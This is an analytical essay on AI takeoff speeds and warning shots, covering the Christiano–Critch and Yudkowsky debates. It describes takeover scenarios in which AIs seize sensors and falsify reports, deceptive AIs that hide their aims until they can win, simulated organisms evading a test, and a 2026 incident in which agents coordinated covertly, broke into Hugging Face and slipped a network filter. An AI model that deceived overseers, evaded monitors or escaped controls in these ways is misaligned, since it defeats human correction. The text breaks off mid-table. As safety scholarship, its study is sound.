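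Eventually the AI systems seize the sensors and data centres, feed themselves perfect reports and stop anyone who tries to intervene. This can happen even if no system has hidden a long-term goal from its trainers. Christiano noted that if the systems did have such goals, the failure would probably come somewhat earlier, because they would only need to prevent people from reclaiming the resources they control.

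In his story, about three years passed between a "kind-of-weird" world and the singularity, and he guessed that it would really take between three and thirty. He thought a much faster takeoff would be scarier and a much slower one significantly less scary, mostly because people would have more time to solve the problems.

Well before the sensors fail in the story, people lose the ability to stop relying on AI systems. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano explained this by comparing AI systems to employees. Once people have delegated their work to 100 billion of them, he said, the AI systems together are much more powerful than humans. People have no other way to get the work done, the AI systems could clearly stop them from going back, and almost everyone doing anything in the world would oppose it.

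### Competition or misalignment?

Critch and Christiano disagreed about what causes the catastrophe in these stories. In the comments on Critch's post, Christiano asked why the Production Web's shareholders get nothing. He argued that a company whose AI served them faithfully would also automate, trade quickly and produce at nearly maximal efficiency. But it would hand over the proceeds when asked, and if oxygen were running out, it would work as hard to secure oxygen as electricity. He concluded that the systems in the story were simply misaligned with their owners.

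Critch replied by describing how an automated chief executive might gradually become less faithful to its board. At first it meets the board regularly so that the board can correct it. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to hold fewer. The chief executive warns that its decisions will drift from what the board wants, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Each company's board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement.

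He also objected to treating alignment as all or nothing. If each decision keeps 99.99 per cent of what the owner wanted, and the losses compound, about 37 per cent is left after 10,000 decisions. Christiano answered that an AI that keeps its owner happy at each step while drifting further from what the owner really wants is a paradigm example of misalignment.

Christiano and Critch still disagreed about how much it costs a competitor to look after people. Christiano thought it cost very little, estimating that someone who saves 95 per cent of their income while everybody else saves 99 per cent would lose only about half their share of the world by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. (If growth is proportional to saving, the loss is closer to a third.) Critch thought that small advantages could still add up if rival countries copied each other's most ruthless companies, and that production-maximisers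 would cooperate well because they had the same goal. Christiano asked for an example, and said that an American manufacturer that freely shared its methods with Chinese ones would do worse than one that sold them.

Shulman argued that honest AI advisers would warn governments that they were about to die. He thought governments could probably agree to stop the race, because a handful of powers control most of the world economy and have regulated companies for much less serious reasons. Critch's reply depended on the change being too subtle to prompt governments to meet. He put the chance of extinction through this kind of gradual race at 10 per cent or more, against about 3 per cent for a unipolar takeover.

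Christiano seems to have the stronger argument about the original Production Web, because its companies plainly stop serving their shareholders. Critch's later version is harder to dismiss, but it depends on boards accepting the loss of control at every step. Rohin Shah, who summarised both stories, thought they would become implausible if either the AIs' bad aims or the race to deploy them were much less severe. AIs with bad aims need someone to deploy them, and a race does less damage if the systems do what people want.

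### Warnings that cost too much

In a fast takeoff, people don't have time to respond to warnings. A story in which the failure takes years needs another explanation for their inaction, and between 2019 and 2021 writers increasingly pointed to competition.

In 2019 Christiano discussed competition between states in one sentence, which said that states that slow AI down "will rapidly fall behind economically and militarily". He relied more on other reasons to explain why people might fail to prevent a sudden catastrophe. Prevention might be expensive, and if people dealt well with small failures, they might never see a medium-sized one that would warn them of the danger.

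In the Production Web, companies compete at almost every step. Critch credited earlier writers for this idea, including Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman for their race model and Scott Alexander for the "ascended economy", a network of companies that runs without humans. Alexander's essay appeared in 2016, before Christiano's. In the race model, competitors cut safety to be the first to build a powerful AI, whereas Critch's companies already have AI and can't stop using it because of competition.

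In Christiano's 2021 story, the pressure falls on states instead. People are frightened and could still shut everything down, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant, so the United States would have to persuade China to stop too. A country's own AIs can produce good forecasts that show this, which gives people a reason not to act on a warning even when they fully believe it.

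This explanation works only if a rival will continue and whoever stops would lose more than the danger people can see. If two countries each expect the AIs to kill everyone, neither gains by racing. So in these stories, acting on the warnings has to mean a large loss, and the warnings have to be ambiguous or come too late.

### Would the AIs fight one another?

A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum argued in 2022 that a slow takeover by many hostile AIs couldn't stay quiet. An AI that wants to turn the world into paperclips threatens both people and an AI that wants pencils. An AI that waits may also be replaced by a version with slightly different goals, because software makers keep releasing new ones.

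The critic's model multiplies an AI's chance of defeating people by its chance of then defeating the other AIs. Suppose the first chance starts at 1 per cent and doubles every year, and all the AIs are equally likely to win the final fight:

- If the number of AIs grows by half each year, then after six years the AI has a 64 per cent chance against people and a one-in-eleven chance against its rivals. Its overall chance has risen to about 5.6 per cent, so it was right to wait.
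- If the number triples each year, its overall chance falls to about 0.7 per cent after one year. It should attack at once, although it will almost certainly fail.

In the second case, people would see repeated failed attacks. AIs might also report one another to win people's trust and remove a competitor. The critic concluded that a slow takeover would come with "a fireworks display of warning shots".

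The reply is that the AIs could cooperate, as the three factory-building DAOs do when they divide the Earth. Suppose three equally strong AIs would otherwise fight until one was left, and the war would destroy a tenth of everything. Each AI would get 30 per cent of the original total on average by fighting and 33 per cent by dividing it, but each must trust the others to respect the borders. The critic thought such alliances would be unstable, since an AI may gain an advantage by attacking first and there is no friendly authority to punish it.

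Christiano had already answered a similar question about his own story. He said its AIs were constantly competing, for example by writing advertisements for rival hamburger chains. But many of them would do well in a world where people were deceived, so they would tend to bring that world about, perhaps without any explicit agreement. Another reader asked why an inspector AI wouldn't earn a large reward by exposing the plan to seize the cameras. Christiano agreed that it would, if people could understand its explanation. His story therefore depends on plans that people wouldn't recognise as bad even after someone had pointed out every catch.

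The infighting objection is strongest against the bang, in which the systems have separate goals and hide them. It is weak against the whimper, because no system is waiting to attack and there is no conspiracy to expose.

### Losing influence without a takeover

In "Gradual Disempowerment", published in January 2025, Jan Kulveit and five colleagues, including Critch's co-author Krueger, went further in this direction. They argued that economies, cultures and states have served people partly because they needed people to work, buy, fight and pay taxes. If AI does these things more cheaply, these institutions lose a reason to serve people.

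A government that gets 90 per cent of its revenue from income tax soon runs out of money if most citizens stop working in protest. The same strike costs it very little if 90 per cent of its revenue comes from taxes on automated companies. Citizens may still have the vote, but they have lost one way to put pressure on the government. Kulveit and colleagues expected losses of influence in different areas to reinforce one another, because companies with more economic power can also influence politics and culture.

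This argument depends on AI replacing people in nearly all the roles that give them influence, and on people not using their remaining power to protect themselves in time. It doesn't depend on an AI that hides its goals or on a moment of takeover. Shulman's objection to Critch applies here too, since governments with honest advisers could see the problem coming. But a gradual loss of influence may frighten governments less than the prospect of being killed.

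## Fire alarms and warning shots

Christiano wrote in 2018 that policy-makers in a slow takeoff would have time to understand AI and respond to it. People who find slow takeoff reassuring usually have something like this in mind, and it contains three claims:

1. Limited but dangerous events will happen well before any catastrophe.
2. People will recognise these events as signs of something worse.
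3. They will respond well enough to prevent it.

Takeoff speed bears directly only on the first claim. If people use weaker AIs for years before the strongest ones arrive, the weaker ones have years to go wrong. But whether people take a failure as a sign of worse to come depends on what it looks like and how the people around them react. A good response also requires a remedy and somebody with the power and motive to use it. Extra time helps with this, but disagreement can use it up.

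Suppose dangerous events have a 50 per cent chance of coming early. If they do, people have a 60 per cent chance of recognising them, and then a 40 per cent chance of responding well. The overall chance of a good response is 12 per cent. If a slow takeoff makes the early events certain and changes nothing else, the overall chance rises to 24 per cent.

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs the reasoning behind OpenAI's strategy. Its two authors, who didn't work at OpenAI and didn't fully accept the argument, add a missing premise. They suppose that leading companies can coordinate once it is clear that systems are dangerous, perhaps because a test reveals a dangerous ability, and that the companies then slow down before anyone releases a truly dangerous system. This assumption about companies has to be defended separately from any forecast of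 smooth progress.

### The smoke-filled room

In October 2017, Yudkowsky, in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, attacked the second claim. He began with a psychology experiment that Latané and Darley (1968) described in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*. Students filled in a questionnaire in a small room. As a textbook from the college CNM explains, the experimenters then released white smoke through a vent and watched through a one-way mirror as it filled the room. The essay gives these results:

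| Who was in the room | Who reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One student alone | 75 per cent of students |
| Three students who knew nothing of the experiment | 3 of 8 groups |
| One student and two actors pretending not to care | 10 per cent of students |

Students who were alone reported the smoke 75 per cent of the time. In five of the eight groups of three, nobody reported it, even when the smoke made them cough. If the students in each group had acted independently, each with the same 75 per cent chance of reporting, somebody would have reported it about 98 per cent of the time.

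Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look panicky. Each student tries to seem calm while glancing at the others, who are doing the same. Latané and Darley favoured a slightly different account, in which people see that the others are relaxed and conclude that there is no danger. A signal that leaving is socially acceptable would help a student who is secretly frightened, but it would do less for one who has decided that the smoke is steam.

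Eight groups is a small sample. Yudkowsky had read several replications and thought the effect was blatant, but he kept some doubt because so much of psychology had failed to replicate. The podcast Skeptoid quotes a later study of video footage from several countries, in which bystanders usually intervened in real fights and were more likely to intervene in busier places. Smoke from a vent is more ambiguous than a fight, so the experiment is better evidence about how people would treat an odd result from an AI laboratory than about how they would treat an AI that had just shut down a city.

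### Why the smoke stays arguable

Yudkowsky then asked why people leave when they hear a fire alarm. He couldn't remember one that had gone off because of an actual fire, so he thought an alarm was weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door. Yet people find it easier to respond to the alarm. He concluded that an alarm works by creating common knowledge. Everybody hears it and knows that the others hear it, so nobody looks foolish for walking out.

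Yudkowsky argued that no development in AI would serve as a fire alarm before AGI itself arrived. One reason is that a surprising achievement can mean either that AI is advancing or that the task was easier than people thought. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, researchers learned mostly that a computer could play chess without general intelligence. Yudkowsky took DeepMind's victory at Go more seriously because its methods looked more general, but he noted that anyone could still publicly dismiss it by saying that Go was easier than expected.

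Yudkowsky also thought experts judged how far away AGI was by how hard their own work felt. He estimated that a graduate student in 2017 could do in a week whatever the whole field could do with neural networks five years earlier. But leading researchers work on whatever is still difficult, so their jobs never feel easy. He cited Wilbur Wright, who reportedly told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. Yudkowsky also cited Enrico Fermi, who was 90 per cent confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible and oversaw the first one three years later.

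At a conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of prominent researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. They had just agreed that AGI was far off, but after a silence only two answered, both tentatively. One proposed a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other named a test of language understanding on which AI scored 50 to 60 per cent, and predicted that it wouldn't reach 80 or 90 per cent. Within about two months, a new paper reported a score of 70 per cent.

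These stories show that experts can be surprised, but Yudkowsky selected them, and it would also be easy to list inventions that arrived later than experts predicted. His stronger point is that an expert who says "fifty years" may know no more when the technology is two years away than when it really is fifty years away.

On the third claim, he proposed a "law of continued failure". His example was a country that protects every bank account with a nine-digit number stored in plain text. If thieves publish a hundred million of these numbers, the country probably won't respond sensibly, because a country that could would already have chosen a better system. He expected governments and researchers who handled the prospect of AGI badly in 2017 to handle a clearer sign of it badly too.

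None of this depends on the speed of takeoff. Yudkowsky gave substantial probability to a secret project that would show few signs of its progress until an event like Hiroshima. But he also imagined many papers, each more frightening than the last, with some sceptics suggesting that AGI might be only fifteen years away and others accusing them of alarmism. A slower takeoff would produce more warning signs, but people could dispute all of them. One reader complained that Yudkowsky had assumed a very fast takeoff, and another replied that Yudkowsky's side argued for that separately.

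Yudkowsky expected that even in the last years or months before AGI, sceptics would point out that no AI could hold a truly sensible conversation. After ChatGPT's release, a reader commented under the essay that the chatbot seemed pretty smart in conversation, and asked whether it was already an AGI or whether the reader's perception was wrong. As Yudkowsky predicted, people disagreed about what this ability meant. But unless ChatGPT was already an AGI, conversation this good came earlier on the way to AGI than he expected.

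### Can people manage without an alarm?

Grace (2021), in the essay *Beyond fire alarms*, agreed that fear of embarrassment makes people less cautious, but doubted that they need an alarm to overcome it. She didn't think that real fire alarms work by creating common knowledge. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a fire alarm rings as well, and the person surrounded by actors still stays in the room. In 1979 a fire in a Woolworths store killed ten people, all of them in the restaurant, where some customers had apparently been unwilling to leave before they finished or paid. (She wasn't sure how good the evidence for this explanation was.)

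Grace thought that when fire alarms work, it is mostly because they wake people up, make an unbearable noise or carry the authority of somebody who will be angry if people stay. Alarms also give people a reason to leave besides their own judgement, so a person who gets up because of an alarm looks more reasonable than one who thinks he smells something. Weaker evidence can help in the same way. For example, Grace thought it was easier to say "have you seen GPT-3 though?" than to say that AI seems scary.

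She described how a group normally deals with a strange smell. One person casually asks if anyone else has noticed it, a second thinks it may be smoke, and a third goes to look. Each step makes the next one less embarrassing. She thought people had come to worry about several large risks in the same way. A few scientists became concerned about recombinant DNA experiments, and their concern led to the Asilomar conference on the risks, though other scientists opposed them until the end. Small groups were investigating ozone depletion before the US National Academy of Sciences endorsed their hypothesis in 1976, and several countries then banned the chemicals responsible.

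Yudkowsky therefore advised people who were waiting for certainty to act at once, because it would never come. Grace advised them to follow the evidence as it accumulated and to correct for their own reluctance to look frightened.

The examples in *Beyond fire alarms* show that concern can grow without an alarm, but not how often it grows fast enough, because people remember the risks that somebody eventually acted on. One reader accepted that most dangers have no alarm but thought this was bad, because it means nobody has set up a way to create common knowledge about those dangers.

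Grace noted that people build alarms, and suggested, not entirely seriously, one that would sound in every building when GPT-7 came out, until the authorities had checked that it was safe. A more practical approach is to write cautious rules long before an emergency, since people can draft a policy without looking frightened. But even a perfect alarm would not settle how much caution is right. Some people may think they should go and have a look when they need to jump out of the window. For example, everyone could see what had happened at Hiroshima, but Japan had still not surrendered when the United States bombed Nagasaki three days later.

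### Warning shots

In March 2020, Kokotajlo (2020) asked on the Alignment Forum, *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?* He defined a warning shot as an event that makes a substantial fraction of the people who matter, such as governments and AI researchers, much more worried about existential risk from AI. By "substantial" he meant more than half of those who had been sceptical or dismissive.

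By this definition, an event that nobody understands is not a warning shot, however dangerous. The definition combines the first two claims, so someone who says slow takeoff will bring warning shots is also making a prediction about sceptics.

Kokotajlo's example was an AI about as clever as a very smart politician that tries to take over the world and gets only as far as North Korea. He doubted that this would happen, because the AI would have to be capable enough to frighten people but not to win, and he thought that range was very narrow. An AI in that range would probably realise that it was too weak to win, and wait. The most plausible exception he could think of was an AI with little to gain from waiting, which might gamble on a 1 per cent chance of success. He put the probability of something like this at about 5 per cent.

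Others who answered Kokotajlo's question were less pessimistic. One thought the bar was too high, since by that standard even COVID-19 would probably not count as a warning shot for worse pandemics. He expected plenty of smaller failures that look like malice, such as AI employees who embezzle, AI assistants who threaten their users, and AI soldiers who desert. He also asked why the range should be narrow if an AI only had to kill many people rather than conquer a country. Another suggested that an AI might not understand that it depends on physical hardware, and might wreck the data centre it runs on.

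Carlsmith, whose report on power-seeking AI first circulated in 2021, uses "warning shots" for cases that people also correct, so the term includes some of the response. He saw a reason for hope in ordinary caution. He expected that if engineers couldn't build planes that reliably stay in the air, people would stop flying after the first accidents, and the same might hold for AI.

But Carlsmith thought trial and error works best when each error stays small. The damage from a collapsed bridge stays in one place, but an engineered virus that escapes from a laboratory spreads, and he thought an AI that can copy itself and seek power is more like the virus. Other technologies became safe through many accidents, but people might not recover from the first accident with a sufficiently capable AI. He was also far from reassured by the safety record of the world's highest-security laboratories and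 nuclear facilities.

### An AI that waits gives no warning

A slow takeoff may not produce even the first kind of event if an AI can hide its aims and has a reason to. Hubinger expected no warning shot by default if AIs are deceptive. In a discussion of his view, one participant objected that this would require AIs to jump suddenly from barely being able to deceive anybody to being able to carry out a treacherous turn together.

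The reply separated three abilities: taking over, deceiving people, and knowing whether one is able to take over. Even if all three improve gradually, the order in which they arrive decides whether there is a warning. Suppose AIs become good enough at deception in year 3, can judge their own chances in year 4 and could win in year 8. No AI makes a failed attempt before then, because those that want power know they would lose. If instead they can't judge their chances reliably until year 10, some overconfident AI will probably try too early, and people will see it fail.

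Carlsmith's report includes a case of hidden behaviour in much simpler systems. The computer scientist Charles Ofria was studying simulated organisms that copy themselves and mutate, and he wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. His program tested each mutant in isolation and deleted it if it reproduced faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop reproducing during it. When Ofria randomised the test conditions, they evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their copying, so some passed the test and went on to copy themselves faster. Selection made the test useless even though the organisms had no plan and didn't understand that anybody was watching.

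The answer about embezzling AI employees also predicted that people would gradually eliminate visible failures until the only ones left involved patient, treacherous AIs. The earlier failures would then serve as a warning only to the extent that people were willing to generalise from them.

### What the pandemic suggested

COVID-19 gave writers an example of governments reacting to a danger that experts had predicted. In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna compared the pandemic to a slow takeoff because people had the chance to learn from earlier cases, act on early signs and agree in time that there was a problem. SARS had shown what a coronavirus could do, but many countries had not prepared for another. They then failed to use most of February 2020 to buy protective equipment and increase testing. As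 late as March, some articles still described the disease as no worse than flu.

One reader thought the pandemic was closer to a fast takeoff, since it went from a local outbreak to a global emergency in a few months. Krakovna replied that the response in 2020 resembled a takeoff lasting months, but the years of poor preparation before it resembled a slow one. Other readers expected institutions to fail differently with AI, because different agencies would be involved and a slow takeoff would give them longer to learn.

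In the pandemic, the first claim was clearly true, but the other two became true only partly and late. This one case refutes the idea that an early sign guarantees a good response, though it can't show how often institutions fail.

A small disaster could even make a good response less likely. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* considers a severe pandemic caused with the help of AI. Governments would have to spend their time and money on the sick, leaving fewer officials to draft AI rules while AI development continued at nearly its old speed. The essay adds that people might never connect the pandemic to AI, and so might not take it as a warning. They still disagree about the origin of COVID-19, for example.

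### The summer of 2026

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 26 August OpenAI published the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation of the agents' behaviour.

METR counted about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. This strongly supports at least one form of the first claim, since AIs harmed a real company long before they could have taken over the world. It is weaker evidence about hidden long-term aims. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, which resembles Christiano's systems that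 chase measured results. An AI waiting for its chance would have had good reason not to take part.

Recognition was slower. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th, but OpenAI didn't establish until the 20th that its own agents were probably responsible. People then disagreed about how to respond. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for companies to pace their work on the most advanced AI, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Three days later, ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. Kokotajlo's standard was that the event should convert most sceptics. Amodei and Altman had been talking about the dangers of AI for years, so their agreement doesn't show that it did.

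There was a real response, and part of it delayed OpenAI's own work. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI reported that it had paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release, and had kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent in another training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and announced a much wider pause in training of its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the wider pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites.

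These pauses count against the view that competition will always keep companies from stopping. They also show that noticing a problem is easier than fixing it, since the September escape came less than a month after OpenAI restarted its largest run. The companies mostly acted separately. In August, Anthropic, whose models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, announced its own pause in some of its riskier training.

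On 29 September, eleven weeks after the break-in, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on AI. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. This was fast for a government, although the timing doesn't prove that the break-in caused it. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so it isn't yet the coordinated slowdown that the argument for a safe slow takeoff assumes. A company that expects a rival to keep training can still do the same.

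## The 2021 MIRI conversations

In the autumn of 2021, Yudkowsky argued about takeoff and AI safety with several people who disagreed with him, in private Discord channels that MIRI had set up. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, moderated the opening discussions between Yudkowsky and Ngo. Christiano, Shulman, Shah and Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at the funder Open Philanthropy, joined later. MIRI published the logs from November 2021 to March 2022, ending with *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), and then invited readers to ask questions. According to the preface to the first log, the editors fixed typos and added paragraph breaks but otherwise changed as little as possible.

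### Five per cent growth until the end

On 14 September, Yudkowsky read Christiano's "Takeoff Speeds" at Ngo's request, typing his reactions as he read. The essay describes opponents who expect economic growth to go from 3 per cent a year to 3,000 per cent without a period of 30 per cent growth in between. In the log of Yudkowsky and Christiano's discussion, Yudkowsky denied holding this view. He expected growth to stay at about 5 per cent a year until an AI killed everyone within seconds, so economic statistics would never show the change.

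Yudkowsky accepted Christiano's premise that a slightly worse AI comes before an incredibly intelligent one, but thought it proved very little. He pointed out that an hour before the first nuclear reactor went critical, its builders had an almost critical reactor that was useless as a source of power. He also asked which earlier company had 95 per cent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and was now worth a tenth of Amazon.

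If each generation of neutrons in a reactor is 0.1 per cent smaller than the last, almost none are left after 10,000 generations, but if each is 0.1 per cent larger, there are about 22,000 times as many as at the start. Yudkowsky thought self-improvement might work the same way, with a small change in an AI's design turning improvements that fade out into improvements that build on one another.

Christiano measured progress by how much AI speeds up research, whatever the AI's design. He expected that at some point AI would make the whole field twice as fast, perhaps twice as fast again six months later, and again three months after that. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, research is eight times as fast after 21 months, and all the remaining doublings fit into the next three months. Christiano's takeoff, like Yudkowsky's, therefore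 ends very abruptly. They disagreed about the months before that, when Christiano expected AI to be doing a lot of valuable work already. He argued that if one AI could go through an intelligence explosion in a day, a system built years earlier could have done so in a month, and the explosion would have happened then.

Yudkowsky also doubted that output would rise beforehand because he thought regulation held back the economy more than a shortage of ideas did. Engineers could already design a vaccine in a day, but they needed years to get permission to sell it. An AI that could build houses cheaply would face the same laws that stop people from building them. Christiano replied that AI could still produce factories, solar panels, robots and power lines, and that every country was unlikely to forbid all of this. Yudkowsky answered that the whole developed world rejects open borders, so countries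 can make the same mistake without coordinating.

If Yudkowsky was right about regulation, flat growth is a poor measure of how capable AI has become. This weakens Christiano's test, but it doesn't show that takeoff will be fast, because permit requirements could also delay the use of capable AI for ten years.

### Where the money goes

Christiano expected useful earlier versions mainly because of investment. He guessed that the world was spending around $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research, and expected this to reach trillions. "Takeoff Speeds" argues that if somebody can raise the money to train an AI that could take over the world, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for somebody else to spend half as much six months earlier on an AI that merely transforms the world. DeepMind made a leap at Go because it was a large laboratory entering a field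 where individual programmers had set the standard. Christiano didn't expect such leaps in an industry that had already spent trillions. He said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if spending jumped from $100 billion in total to $1 trillion in a single year.

Yudkowsky replied that this works only if everyone already knows which research to fund. He used the investor Peter Thiel's idea of a "secret", something important that people could know but few do. Before the Wright brothers flew, a great deal of money went into transport but hardly any into their kind of machine. In the same way, trillions of dollars could go into AI while one team spends a billion on the crucial method before anyone else has spent a hundred million on it.

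Yudkowsky admitted that AGI might instead come from a well-known approach pursued by dozens of competitors. This describes the years since fairly well, because several rich companies have trained ever larger language models by similar methods. An unusual design could still overtake them all, but he gave no way to estimate how likely that is, beyond pointing to past inventions that came from the edge of a field.

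### One AI at the end

Yudkowsky gave two reasons to expect a single project to be far ahead. The first depends on a fast takeoff. If one AI had gone through an intelligence explosion and designed nanotechnology, rivals six months behind would not have 95 per cent of its capabilities. The second is that secrets could give one project a large lead, even if the takeoff then lasted years.

Christiano thought it was hard to pull ahead once an industry invested hundreds of billions, though he said it could still happen. Yudkowsky asked how the chip designer Nvidia could then sell its processors at ten times their cost. Christiano answered that competitors had little to gain from catching up while Nvidia sold few chips for AI, and predicted that the markup would shrink. Instead, Nvidia's reported gross margin rose from about 65 per cent in the financial year that ended in January 2022 to about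 75 per cent three years later. Christiano's forecast was wrong, at least for that period, although high margins do not give a company anything close to control of the world.

Christiano's "Takeoff Speeds" also claims that if an AI would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, somebody could have spent less on a weaker one earlier, gained a large military advantage and used it to take the owner's resources. This gives a reason to expect the first winner to appear earlier and with a weaker AI, but no reason to expect many winners. Whether there is one winner or several depends on how many projects reach that stage at about the same time, which neither man discussed.

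Yudkowsky thought everyone would die even in a world with no single leader, where dozens of competitors advanced by small steps, and that if one careful developer held back, another would go ahead. In his scenario, as in the 2013 race model, there are many projects beforehand and one decisive AI at the end.

Yudkowsky thought that having a single leading project mattered more for survival. According to Shah's summary of the Ngo debate in the Alignment Newsletter (2022), he expected some careless developer to eventually destroy the world unless somebody first used AI for a "pivotal act", one that stops everyone else from building a dangerous system. His example was an AI that makes tiny machines to melt every advanced AI chip. To carry out a pivotal act, a careful project must be far enough ahead to act before the careless ones catch up.

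### Hiding almost everything

Yudkowsky's clearest argument about concealment is that AI behaviour can change suddenly even if progress is smooth. Before an AI can hide everything it does from its operators, he argued, there will be one that can hide only 95 per cent. The weaker AI won't try anything, because it doesn't want to get caught.

Suppose a takeover takes 100 separate acts, and the AI will attempt it only if it has at least a 50 per cent chance of finishing unnoticed. If the operators have a 5 per cent chance of noticing each act, the AI has a 0.6 per cent chance of finishing unnoticed. That rises to 37 per cent if they have a 1 per cent chance of noticing each act, and to 61 per cent if they have a 0.5 per cent chance. A small improvement in the AI's ability to hide therefore takes it from perfect obedience to an attack.

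Yudkowsky suggested that the two AIs might be only two hours apart, but the argument would also work if they were two years apart. The operators would then have two years to look for bad aims in an AI that does nothing wrong, either by examining its inner workings or by offering it fake chances to misbehave. If they had only two hours, they could hardly do either.

Yudkowsky thought even an early sign might mislead people. He expected that an AI that only partly understood its situation would avoid some things its operators objected to, and that they would conclude it was a good AI.

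### Safe while weak

Ngo and Yudkowsky spent most of their first conversation on whether people could align a powerful AI at all. Shah's summary of Yudkowsky's case runs roughly as follows:

1. People will keep improving AI until they have AGI, and then either the world ends or somebody uses the AI for a pivotal act.
2. Either way, the AI has to produce plans that change the world, which involves predicting obstacles and finding ways around them.
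3. Training selects systems that are good at this, but it doesn't determine what goal the plans serve. For most goals, it helps to survive and to gain power.
4. None of the methods that people have proposed would prevent this.

Much of the fourth step concerns methods that work only on weak systems. As with deceptive alignment, an honest system and one that lies only when nobody can check give the same results while engineers can still retrain them. Once the dishonest system is strong enough to prevent retraining, the engineers can't rely on trial and error, because a failure could kill them.

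Ngo suggested several ways to avoid the danger. People might use AIs to do better alignment research, which might not require the AIs to make long-term plans in the real world. They might build an AI that only proposes plans and leaves people to carry them out. Or they might train systems that care about how a plan works as well as about its outcome. Yudkowsky objected that the search for an effective plan is itself dangerous. For example, if an AI proposes a thousand-step recipe for curing all cancers, the people carrying it out may not understand what step 600 does. They would in effect be acting for the AI, and their judgement would not provide the protection it was meant to.

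Ngo's proposal that AI could help with alignment research is harder to dismiss. A system that checks proofs or finds mistakes in other systems can be very useful without being able to reorganise the world. The debate didn't settle whether such help would be enough, which depends on how good an AI can become at research before it also becomes good at planning against its owners.

Yudkowsky's claim holds even if takeoff is slow. If AI takes twenty years to become dangerous, some system will still be the first that can defeat everyone, and nobody will have tested a safety method on a system with that ability. Takeoff speed affects how similar that system is to the last one developers could test. If the two differ by a month of steady progress, a method that worked on the earlier system has a fair chance of working on the later one. Yudkowsky's argument about concealment gives a reason to doubt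 this, because two nearly identical systems may behave very differently if only one expects to win.

In their second conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky turned to recursive self-improvement. Ngo thought Yudkowsky's early writing had relied too heavily on it as an abstract idea, and that Yudkowsky's view of planning and goals had a related flaw. In both cases, Ngo worried that a simple theory might be right about extreme cases but a poor guide to the systems people build first. Yudkowsky told Christiano that, from 2015 to 2020, AI had advanced further without self-improvement than he would have expected.

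### Would anyone react?

Christiano had predicted that weaker AI would have everyone "freaking out" before the strongest AI arrived. Yudkowsky compared this to the COVID-19 pandemic. The world was in a sense freaking out, he wrote, but American regulators kept working slowly, and rich countries lost interest in building more vaccine factories once they had their own doses. He thought Christiano was imagining that the public would react like people who already worry about AI.

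He also doubted that a smaller disaster would have to come first. Terrorists can fly large planes into buildings and kill three thousand people without anyone first flying a small plane into a building and killing a hundred. If a smaller attack does come first, it doesn't get a proportional share of public attention.

Yudkowsky was no more hopeful about laboratories. In one scenario he sketched, a company finds that its AI is good at building AIs and gives it ten times as much computing power. The staff seriously consider telling Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, but decide not to. Even if developers recognised the danger and stopped to work on it, Yudkowsky expected that they would fail to align the system, and that they or somebody else would then go ahead anyway.

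Christiano thought things would probably be clear to everyone by about six months before the end. Yudkowsky was more pessimistic about people's ability to "notice what reality is screaming in their faces". Their disagreement was partly about whether people would recognize what was happening, which a forecast of AI progress can't settle.

### Why they couldn't find a bet

Christiano kept asking Yudkowsky for predictions and objected that Yudkowsky took AlphaGo and GPT-3 as evidence for his view without having said beforehand what that view ruled out.

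Evidence favours one theory over another only if the theories give it different probabilities. Yudkowsky's theory made definite predictions about what happens after an AI passes the threshold, but was compatible with almost anything before that. Christiano thought it should at least predict sudden jumps in the value of AI in some industries. But Yudkowsky expected regulation and slow adoption to keep even a brilliant prototype from earning much.

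Christiano and Yudkowsky compared predictions on several subjects. Christiano expected income from Codex, OpenAI's new coding model, to start at under $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky was willing to bet on "literally anything else", but Christiano said he was no more confident than Yudkowsky that Codex would succeed, and that only a big jump would surprise him. Neither expected a distinctive jump in graphs of AI performance against model size.

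Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10 per cent in a single year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky agreed that such growth, if AI clearly caused it, would look like the beginning of Christiano's scenario. But if they bet on whether this growth would happen, Yudkowsky could win only when the world ended.

In November, Yudkowsky named three outcomes that he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own: fairly ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, world output doubling within four years, and a single model costing $10 trillion to train. Christiano didn't expect programmers to earn that much, and he expected a $10 trillion model only after people had already faced the danger from AI. He gave a 25 per cent chance of four consecutive years of growth above 10 per cent before 2045.

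### The Olympiad bet

They eventually found a disagreement about mathematics. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives secondary-school pupils six hard problems over two days. In February 2022 Christiano set out both forecasts in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*:

| Claim about the Olympiads of 2022 to 2025 | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
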